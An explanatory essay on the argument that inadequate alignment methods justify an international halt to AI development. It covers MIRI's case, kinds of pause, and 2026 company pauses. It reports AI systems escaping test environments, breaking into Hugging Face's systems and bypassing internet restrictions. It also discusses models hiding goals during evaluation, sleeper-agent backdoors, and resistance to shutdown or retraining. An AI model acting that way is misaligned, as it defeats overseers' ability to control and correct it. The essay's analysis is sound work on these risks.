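# The argument from inadequate alignment methods to an international halt of AI development

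## The pessimist claim and how it became a call to stop

Since 2023, a number of AI researchers and public figures have asked governments to stop the development of AI systems more capable than today's, worldwide and with no fixed end date. The researchers behind the demand make it mainly because they think the methods AI companies use to make present systems behave well would fail on superintelligence (AI substantially more capable than people at all cognitive tasks). They expect that failure to end in catastrophe, either human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. In this debate, a pessimist is someone who thinks present methods would probably fail to prevent such a catastrophe. The best-known advocate of the argument is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. People much less pessimistic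 than MIRI have also joined the call to stop.

### How developers train and align a model

A frontier model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. The numbers start out random. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the network, which at each point assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. A formula called the loss function scores how far the prediction was from the text's actual next word. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower the score, and shifts the parameter slightly that way. After a vast number of these steps, the network can continue almost any text sensibly. Whatever it can do with grammar or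 chemistry comes from these adjustments, not from rules that someone wrote into it.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, or at least not do great harm by acting against those intentions. Much of this work comes after the first stage of training. *The Problem*, MIRI's overview of its case, describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as the most important technique in current use. People rate or compare the model's answers, the developer typically trains a second model to predict those ratings, and further training adjusts the main model's parameters to favour outputs that would rate well. Developers also test how their models act in situations where they might misbehave. Researchers in a younger field, interpretability, study a network's internals to work out how it produces its outputs.

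Training on human ratings is already known to make models flatter users and put style over substance, because raters reward both. The larger limit is that the method depends on raters being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, acknowledged this limit in July 2023, when it announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence. In the passage that MIRI quotes, the company wrote that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us" and that its existing techniques would therefore not scale. It disbanded the team ten months later. Doubt about the methods therefore extends beyond MIRI, but the pessimists also give reasons why the fault is deep and why nobody could repair it afterwards.

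### The claim

MIRI's argument begins with the claim that AIs are "grown" rather than designed. Engineers choose the learning algorithm and the data, and the algorithm produces the inner workings. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, compared this in a television interview to designing the principle of evolution. MIRI extends the comparison to goals. Natural selection favoured the passing on of genes, but the creatures it produced pursue other things that used to go along with it. People like sweet and fatty food, for example, which was a fair guide to nutrition before junk food existed. MIRI expects that a system trained towards some target will likewise end up pursuing a proxy that matches the target during training but diverges from it in new conditions.

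Researchers divide the alignment problem into outer alignment, which is choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue, and inner alignment, which is getting any chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment more fundamental, because training works on behaviour that developers can observe and score, and they have no method for installing a particular inner property or checking that it is there. Interpretability research might one day make such checks possible, but MIRI quotes Neel Nanda, who leads that work at Google DeepMind, as saying in June 2024 that it was "absolutely ridiculous" to infer from progress in the field that researchers were on top of the problem.

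On this view, tests do not solve the problem, because a system that has no chance of taking power is in a different situation from one that does. MIRI compares this to judging a candidate for high office by giving him power in a board game while he knows you are watching. If a system has goals its developers would reject, and is capable enough to recognise a test, then behaving well until the test is over serves those goals. MIRI cites the "Sleeper Agents" experiment of January 2024, in which researchers at Anthropic gave a model secret instructions in training and the model kept them hidden during evaluation. Because the researchers planted the instructions, the result is much better evidence about whether tests would catch concealment than about how often concealment would arise by itself.

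Machine learning researchers make progress by failing, adjusting and trying again, but MIRI argues that they could not do this with a superintelligence that had the wrong goals. A system is less likely to achieve almost any goal if its operators switch it off or retrain it towards a different one, so a capable system pursuing a goal would treat both as obstacles. It would also benefit from more resources and control, whatever its goal. MIRI compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces only because captures help it win. The argument does not require the system to have malice or humanlike desires. MIRI expects that people would lose a contest with such a system, which would then use the planet in ways that leave no room for them. Developers would therefore have to succeed on what MIRI calls "the first critical try". They would have to solve many problems that do not appear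 in weaker systems, so they would have no experience of solving them.

Inadequate alignment methods are a reason to stop AI development only if there would otherwise be too little time to find better ones. MIRI concluded from its own estimates that there would be. It could "easily" see the work taking multiple generations of researchers. Yet when it polled most of its research staff in autumn 2023, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area, was nine years away. The mean was 14.6 years, with one outlier at 52. These are the opinions of a small group selected for taking the danger seriously, but the gap between nine years and several generations explains why MIRI stopped relying on research alone.

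### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The first widely noticed demand was much milder. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on every AI laboratory to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than ...", OpenAI's newest model at the time. If the laboratories did not pause quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. Systems that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". On 29 March Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The total on the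 institute's site later passed 31,000.

The letter did not rest on the pessimist claim. It listed propaganda and job losses alongside the loss of control, and stated that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. A six-month stop makes sense as time to agree on procedures, but makes little sense as time to develop a science of alignment that may be decades away.

Yudkowsky raised that objection the same month in TIME magazine. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* argued that the letter asked for too little and ended with the demand "Shut it all down." According to MIRI's later summary, the minimum policy he described was an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, under an international agreement with real enforcement. He also wrote that allied nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange if reducing the danger from such runs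 required it. MIRI reports that the article was TIME's most visited page for a week.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists in signing the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not call for a halt to AI development, but MIRI saw it as evidence that a subject officials had treated as fringe was becoming respectable.

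The institute changed course that year, as it had before, and announced the change in January 2024. Yudkowsky had helped found MIRI to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He dropped that assumption around 2003 and turned to the alignment problem. In December 2020 his colleague Nate Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Under the new strategy, MIRI put policy first and sought an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of reckless hands. Communications work would support that aim, and technical research would continue at a lower priority.

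MIRI had become less hopeful that a technical solution would come in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected. It had become more hopeful about political action, partly because of the reception of the TIME article and a US Senate forum that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking those present for their probability of doom. Still, in the same post MIRI rated policy efforts of this kind "very unlikely to save us", and chose them because every other plan it knew of looked worse. As a fallback it proposed an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if governments later decided they had to.

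By spring the wording was stronger. The staff wrote in MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) of hitting the brakes on frontier development "for a very long time". A month later MIRI said its communications team aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and it has since drafted an international agreement for that purpose.

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in the January post, writing that she thought research was the institute's greater strength in the longer run. She expected more from persuading decision-makers at the laboratories and building an academic consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. In the comments, one reader guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and argued that so few failures were weak evidence that the problem would stay unsolved.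 This reader thought a solution within ten years was possible. Another commenter, defending MIRI's position, was willing to rely on the premise that "we won't crack open alignment in time", and said they would be much less keen on government intervention without it.

Yudkowsky and Soares took the case to the general public in September 2025 with a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that if any group anywhere builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Lawfare). They do not claim to know when this would happen, but they think the outcome is easier to predict than the date, just as one can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt but not where each molecule will go.

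The book's title makes the qualifications in that sentence easy to miss. The prediction is about present techniques, and MIRI has written that never building smarter-than-human systems would also be tragic. It wants a halt that ends when somebody knows how to proceed safely. *Book Review*, a long and mostly admiring discussion of the book, states the conditions in brackets and adds "probably" before "dies". It still concludes that building superintelligence under anything like current conditions would be highly unwise.

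On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, released the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed the contrast with the temporary pause of 2023. The statement replaces the letter's six-month limit with these two conditions for lifting the prohibition. It also covers only superintelligence, whereas the letter covered any system more powerful than GPT-4, and it does not specify how close to superintelligence a developer may come.

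The signatories named in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in AI, as well as Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry. One of the institute's pages gives a total of 71,390 signatures and another gives 134,015, presumably from different dates. Most signatories are members of the public, so neither total is much evidence of expert opinion. The institute also published a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 per cent "don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure appears to include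 everyone except the 5 per cent who favoured unregulated development, and not favouring unregulated development is different from opposing a race.

Signatories did not have to share MIRI's view of the odds, or even consider the measure a ban. Stuart Russell, a signatory and co-author of the standard AI textbook, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He saw it as a way to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think has a significant chance of causing extinction.

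### How likely the callers think catastrophe is

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Hinton has called 10 per cent within twenty years "a reasonable number" to give a government, but in April 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50 per cent. In August 2023, Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team, put the probability of an extinction-level catastrophe between 10 and 90 per cent.

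These figures are hard to compare. MIRI's is conditional on government inaction, Hinton's lower one has a time limit, and Leike's range is so wide that it is barely an estimate. MIRI also chose the quotations for a document meant to persuade, so they cannot stand in for a survey. They do show that someone can be alarmed without thinking doom is the most likely outcome. A 10 per cent chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 800 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. For someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, the case for a halt depends less on whether MIRI is right about the odds than on whether a halt would reduce the risk and what people would give up for it.

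## Kinds of stopping, from a slowdown to a ban

The kind of stop determines whether it would reduce the risk and what people would give up for it. During 2026 reporters wrote about AI "pauses" and "slowdowns" as different as an 11-day break in part of one company's work and an open letter that didn't stop any work. MIRI wants a much larger stop than any of these. The proposals differ in what stops, who stops, what triggers the stop, how long it lasts and what ends it.

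A developer can stop one part of the work on a frontier model while the others continue. In pretraining, the first stage, the network learns to continue text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks and further training favours whatever scored well. Researchers meanwhile look for better methods. Once a model works, the company's own staff use it, often to help build the next one, and customers get it on release. A company that delays only the release can still use the model internally. That would not satisfy a pessimist, because a dangerous system could do harm before any customer had access to it. OpenAI itself wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

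Frontier development means training AI systems more capable than any that exist, and doing research towards them. Pacing slows this work without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. A pause stops it for a limited or expected time, and can involve one developer or many. A conditional pause is a commitment to stop only if a stated danger sign appears and safeguards are not ready. A halt stops frontier development with no fixed end date, and governments would lift it only once stated exit conditions were met. A permanent ban stops frontier development with no exit conditions.

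| | What stops | Who stops | Trigger | Length | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Nothing entirely; work goes more slowly | One developer or many | Capabilities outrunning safety work | As long as the gap lasts | Safety work catching up |
| Pause | Whatever the developer or agreement names | One developer or many | A decision, often after an incident | Limited or expected | A date, or a finished repair |
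| Conditional pause | Whatever the commitment names | Usually one developer | A danger sign named in advance, without safeguards ready | Until safeguards are ready | Adequate safeguards, or an escape clause |
| Halt | Frontier development | Everyone | The present state of alignment methods | No fixed date | Exit conditions |
| Permanent ban | Frontier development, or superintelligence alone | Everyone | A judgement that nobody should ever build it | For good | Only a repeal |

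The 2023 open letter asked for a pause of at least six months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted an international agreement for a halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban or limit dangerous research until development could proceed without catastrophic risks. People would keep access to today's AI applications, such as ChatGPT. The "prohibition" in the *Statement on Superintelligence* is also closer to a halt than to a permanent ban, because it comes with conditions for lifting it.

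Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, the company's own rules tying further training or release to capability tests and safeguards, contains a conditional pause. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a post on the forum LessWrong that imagines the company having to use the rule, quotes the policy as requiring Anthropic to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" if the danger sign appears while it is ahead of its competitors. The delay must last until the company has a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained", but the obligation also ends once it has used up its lead. The pause can therefore end before the danger is resolved, unlike the kind of halt MIRI wants.

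### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of a few sentences. One copy lists 1,171 signatories, and the number had reached 1,324 when Willison, a software developer, blogged about it. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They also say that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole field.

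The signatories ask the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement does not specify any work that should stop, or what would trigger a slowdown, how long it would last or what would end it. The signatories want the option to slow development, and someone could support having that option while thinking that nobody should use it yet.

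News reports blurred the difference between asking for a slowdown and asking for the means to slow down. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that the signatories had urged the government to slow the pace of development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stayed closer to the letter's text, writing that they wanted the means to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories call for neither a stop nor a pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, made the same distinction and strongly endorsed the request as preparation for future coordination.

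Some people wanted to go further. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, commented beside his signature that he would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. In September, legislators writing on the letterhead of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier developers to "immediately establish" a jointly negotiated pacing framework that third parties could verify. They wanted an actual slowdown by many developers until safety work had demonstrably overtaken the race for capabilities.

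### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

Companies have also stopped some of their own work, on a smaller scale. In July, OpenAI models escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed these workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

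On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold. The company cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, was likely to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in its own safety rules. This level is a capability threshold, meaning a measured ability at which a rule requires new safeguards or a stop. Many Astra workloads stayed on hold until engineers could move them into more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

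OpenAI continued other work during the two-week pause. It ran smaller-scale training and evaluations to check its safeguards before starting the large run, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued. Work on Astra also continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and would need stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI paused one kind of training, but its frontier development as a whole only slowed, so its own description, that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", is accurate.

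The August announcement also contained a small conditional pause. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity. Such a commitment does little good if staff and software do not act on the warning in time. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run did not stop automatically, although it was expected to. Staff were confused about whether it should have stopped, and ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

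OpenAI then announced a broader stop. It would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. (Inference means running a trained model.) It also said it would never resume training the model involved. It is unclear whether "with tool-use" limits only the inference or the training too. If it limits the training, pretraining, in which a model predicts text without using tools, may have continued throughout.

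The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it ended this pause after 11 days, resuming RL training and internal inference on 1 October. OpenAI disclosed the resumption only on 23 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents found and barred internet access before restarting.

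The September pause bound only OpenAI, and the conditions for ending it concerned a fault in network security that engineers could expect to repair in days. MIRI's condition for ending a halt is a science of alignment, which it thinks could take generations. The pause did resemble a halt a little, in that it had no fixed end date and OpenAI had stated what would end it. But OpenAI set those conditions itself and cited its own tests as grounds for resuming. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, reported other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, based on a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

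Anthropic had made some temporary pauses over the summer. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) welcomed them, though some wanted more. On 30 November the company went further, without an incident to prompt it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also proposes legislation, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment work. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then.

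Anthropic is also trying out a rule for each new model that "advances the frontier". For 14 days after training such a model, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The rule restricts only this internal use, so staff may still use the model for alignment and security work. It is a form of pacing rather than a conditional pause, because it applies to every such model whether or not a danger sign appears. Amodei presents it as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which do the same in turn.

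The postponed pretraining run is harder to classify, because in the same essay Amodei calls "stopping or pausing AI development" both infeasible and undesirable. He is consistent if the phrase refers to AI development as a whole, since Anthropic postponed one training run to pace its work and continued the rest. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian report on the essay, highlights a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale work is continuing and will make up some, but far from all, of the lost time.

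A sceptical blogger at Tech Trenches pointed out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new Claude models on 9 November, although it held back the general release of some newer models until it had better filters against misuse. The blogger found that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. He accepts that the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus is good evidence of a delay, but Anthropic alone decides when the delay has achieved its purpose.

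### Why evidence about one kind of stop may not apply to another

These cases show that an AI company can interrupt dangerous work within days and can voluntarily postpone a major training run, but they don't show that the world could halt. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. Six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead, so a company with that lead could pause for six weeks and still be ahead. A halt lasting years would far outlast any such lead, so no company could carry it out alone and stay at the front. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described even a slowdown as something no single company could risk starting alone. A halt would require rivals and governments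 to stop together and check on one another, and none of the companies' pauses tested whether they can.

Investors' reactions are no better as evidence. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. The rise is therefore weak evidence that markets will tolerate safety delays. We also can't infer much about how investors would react to the end of frontier development from a six-week postponement by a company that is still selling its products.

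Objections to stopping also apply to some kinds and not to others. Amodei gives three: authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. The first applies to a pause by one company or country, but has much less force against a halt that also binds authoritarian states, provided others can verify that they comply. The lost benefits would be greatest under a permanent ban and small for a pause of a few weeks. Amodei's belief that AI can be built safely contradicts the pessimists' premise. If he is right, the case for a halt loses its main support, but pacing may still be worthwhile because, on his own account, safety depends on developers taking enough care.

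Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei expects the company to notice this in time. He also asks Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties, and presumes the answer is no. If so, competition with China is not Amodei's deciding reason against a pause, and an enforceable treaty would not change his mind.

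## The argument set out premise by premise

Someone can reject Amodei's belief that developers can build AI safely, and expect present alignment methods to fail on superintelligence, without concluding that everyone must stop. If superintelligence is a century away, researchers can look for better methods while AI companies carry on. If governments cannot detect secret training runs, a treaty would stop only the developers who honour it. And if fifty years of research would bring nobody closer to a solution, a fifty-year halt would only postpone the catastrophe.

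Getting from the failure of present methods to a halt takes six premises, starting with the pessimist claim itself:

1. Present methods would not prevent catastrophe from superintelligence.
2. Dangerous systems will arrive before better methods do.
3. One builder anywhere is enough to cause the catastrophe.
4. Governments can agree on a halt and enforce it.
5. A halt does less harm than it prevents.
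6. Researchers can use the time gained to produce adequate methods.

The pessimists argue for some of these premises at much greater length than others. Four of the five numbered parts of MIRI's overview are about the danger from AI itself. The fifth, on how "a sufficiently aggressive policy response" could avert the catastrophe, covers nearly all the rest of the argument.

According to The Argument's review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares also argues for its premises unevenly. The reviewer says it defends three at length, which together amount to the pessimist claim, but barely argues for two others that it relies on throughout. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions well but has no long-term goals of its own. The other is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense.

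### Who denies which premise

Five of the six premises are empirical, although most are forecasts that nobody can test in advance. The other premise, that a halt does less harm than it prevents, also depends on a value judgement. The size of the harm is an empirical question, but two people who agree on every forecast could still disagree about how to weigh that harm against a chance of extinction.

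Critics often partly agree with MIRI about current alignment methods. The reviewer in The Argument agrees that current strategies "surely do not suffice", but remained uncertain after reading the book whether developers could shape an AI's wants well enough for people to survive. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven. Amodei denies it because he expects careful developers to succeed.

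The forecast that dangerous systems will arrive first is easier to dispute. MIRI would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away, partly because AI may soon automate AI research. MIRI's treaty paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), cites independent experts whose median dates for that automation range from 2028 to 2033, and says that substantially superhuman AI could follow within months or a few years. The reviewer in The Argument guesses that present projects will produce systems that are superintelligent in some respects but far from generally so. On that view, the book's title is true, but nobody is about to build the general superintelligence it warns about.

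Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, contrasts AI with coal to explain why one builder would be enough to kill everyone. Blocking one coal-fired power station means less carbon dioxide in the air and a slightly cooler world. But if a government shut down 5 per cent of AI research, he argues, the remaining researchers would reach superintelligence a little later and everyone would die then, so the shutdown would not save 5 per cent of the lives. He and Soares also argue that it makes no difference who the builder is. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, part of the book's online supplement, they reject even a joint international project, because its managers would be under pressure to go ahead after a few failed safety tests.

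There are two ways to deny this. The first is to say that a careful builder could keep control, which denies the pessimist claim about methods. Amodei's fear that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first depends on this objection, because their being first is a special danger only if they can control what they build. The second is to say that defensive technology could contain a rogue system. Scher and colleagues answer that some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, favour the attacker. Even where defenders could eventually win, as with hardening infrastructure against cyberattack, they might be behind for a dangerous period. That is a good reason not to rely on defence, but it doesn't show that a single uncontrolled system would end everything.

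Scher and colleagues at MIRI concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to accept a workable agreement. But MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty says that political will is often absent "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a near miss or a surge of public support could change matters quickly. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the open question is whether world leaders will come to believe in the danger, and that stopping would not be unrealistic if they did. The premise therefore has two parts, whether leaders can be persuaded and what they could do afterwards. The reviewer in The Argument, who thinks nobody should be building superintelligence, doubts the first part. They do not expect the world to give up the promised wealth without proof that superintelligence is possible, close and impossible to control.

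Supporters and critics of a halt also agree on some of its drawbacks. Scher and colleagues list several: the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, industry and financial markets would lose money, and governments could abuse their new surveillance powers. They think racing ahead is worse. A blogger who agrees with much of MIRI's account of the danger disagrees in *Comments on MIRI's The Problem*, which calls a long halt "both expensive and risky". One of the risks is overhang, the unused potential in chips or algorithms that builds up during a pause and could be used at once when it ends.

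The philosopher Nick Bostrom objects on different grounds. In a passage that *Against doom and pause AI* quotes, he observes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone now alive is on course to die soon anyway. The strength of this objection depends on how much worse one thinks it is for humanity to go extinct than for everyone now alive to die one by one and leave descendants. People who care a great deal about future generations will think extinction is far worse.

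The last premise, that researchers could make good use of the time, has both supporters and doubters. MIRI wants the time partly for research into how to design superhuman minds safely. But in its overview, MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would correctly identify solutions "that won't kill us". It thinks too few experts can recognise a lethal proposal, and the organisers would have to find them among many people with strong incentives to oversell their own ideas. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares therefore put some of their hope in cognitively enhanced researchers.

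A commenter on *New report*, MIRI's LessWrong announcement of the treaty, sympathises with pausing until people can enhance human intelligence, but thinks the treaty would substantially slow practical safety work on systems like today's. The commenter sees this as a major point against the treaty and a sign that MIRI has no good exit plan. They would let development continue whenever a developer could show that it can keep a system from doing harm even if the system is misaligned. MIRI does not think such a demonstration would be trustworthy, so the two disagree about when to end a halt as well as about the value of the time it would buy.

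### When an unlikely halt is worth attempting

If someone gives each of the six premises an 80 per cent chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all six hold is only about 26 per cent. But an attempt that probably fails can still be worthwhile if success would achieve enough and failure would cost little. Comparing the outcomes requires three estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Let r0 be the risk if nobody attempts a halt, r1 the risk if the attempt succeeds, and r2 the risk if it fails. If the chance of success is p, the overall risk after making the attempt is p × r1 + (1 − p) × r2. Ignoring other costs, the attempt is worth making if this is lower than r0. Provided that failure is worse than success, this means:

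p > (r2 − r0) / (r2 − r1)

The numerator is the risk that a failed attempt adds, and the denominator is the difference in risk between failing and succeeding. The first three premises determine r0, and the prospects for agreement and enforcement determine p. The value of r1 depends heavily on whether researchers can use the time a halt would provide. The value of r2 depends on the situation a failed attempt would leave, such as one in which only the most careful developers had stopped.

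The figures in this table are invented, since nobody can measure the real ones.

| Case | r0 | r1 | r2 | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pessimist | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 3.5% |
| Strong pessimist, if failure makes catastrophe certain | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 8.3% |
| Strong pessimist, if a halt barely helps | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 67% |
| Moderate | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 50% |
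| Moderate, if failure does almost no harm | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.101 | 2% |

For the strong pessimist in the top row, a failed attempt adds 2 percentage points of risk, and failure is 57 points worse than success. The attempt therefore reduces risk if its chance of success is above 0.02/0.57, or about 3.5 per cent. The moderate thinks a successful halt would cut the risk in half, a reduction of 5 points, and a failed attempt would add 5 points, so the attempt has to be more likely to succeed than to fail.

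The strong pessimist already puts the risk of catastrophe at 95 per cent, so even a failed attempt that made catastrophe certain would add only 5 points, and a success chance of 8.3 per cent would justify trying. This is how MIRI could rate policy work "very unlikely to save us" in 2024 and adopt it anyway. It also helps explain Yudkowsky's views on enforcement. He would have diplomats warn North Korea, which he says is believed to have about 50 nuclear bombs, that other countries would use conventional weapons to destroy any unmonitored data centre it built from stolen chips. He does not expect North Korea to retaliate with nuclear weapons, but he would accept that risk rather than leave the data centre standing. The risk is much harder to justify for someone who puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent.

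Harms other than catastrophe also matter more to the moderate. Suppose both think that losing the benefits given up in a successful halt would be as bad as another 3 percentage points of risk. Adding 0.03 to r1 raises the pessimist's break-even chance from 3.5 to 3.7 per cent, and the moderate's from 50 to 71 per cent. The two can therefore agree on the value of the lost benefits and still disagree about whether those benefits should decide the question.

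The pessimist's case depends heavily on r1, which has to include the risk after the halt ends. If a successful halt would leave the risk at 95 per cent, the attempt would need a 100 per cent chance of success to break even. If it lowered the risk by only one point, the attempt would need a 67 per cent chance, which is higher than the moderate's figure. MIRI's reasons for a high r0 are also reasons for a high r1. A team that tried to build superintelligence after a thirty-year halt would still have to succeed on the first critical try, and somebody would still have to tell good alignment proposals from lethal ones. MIRI's figure of more than 90 per cent is an estimate of r0, so it doesn't show how much a halt would help.

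A pessimist therefore needs a reason to think that time would change the odds. Scher and colleagues suggest that by the time the halt ends, alignment researchers might have a years-long record of solving related problems and an established consensus on which methods work. If this never happened, governments could keep the halt in place, and r1 would stay low as long as they could enforce it. But a halt that nobody can ever lift is in practice a permanent ban, which would forgo far more benefits and which MIRI does not want.

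A halt that only postponed a catastrophe would still have some value. The rule treats a catastrophe in five years as no better or worse than one in fifty, but most people would give up a lot for the extra forty-five years.

### Whether a 10 per cent risk is enough

Advocates of a halt often say that their case does not require MIRI's odds. Scher and colleagues write that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable" and that many experts think the chance is around that high. They support the second claim, fairly loosely, with a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In it, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents therefore gave less than 10 per cent, and extinction was only one example of an extremely bad outcome. Still, a large minority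 of experts gave 10 per cent or more, which is enough to make it worth testing the claim that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable.

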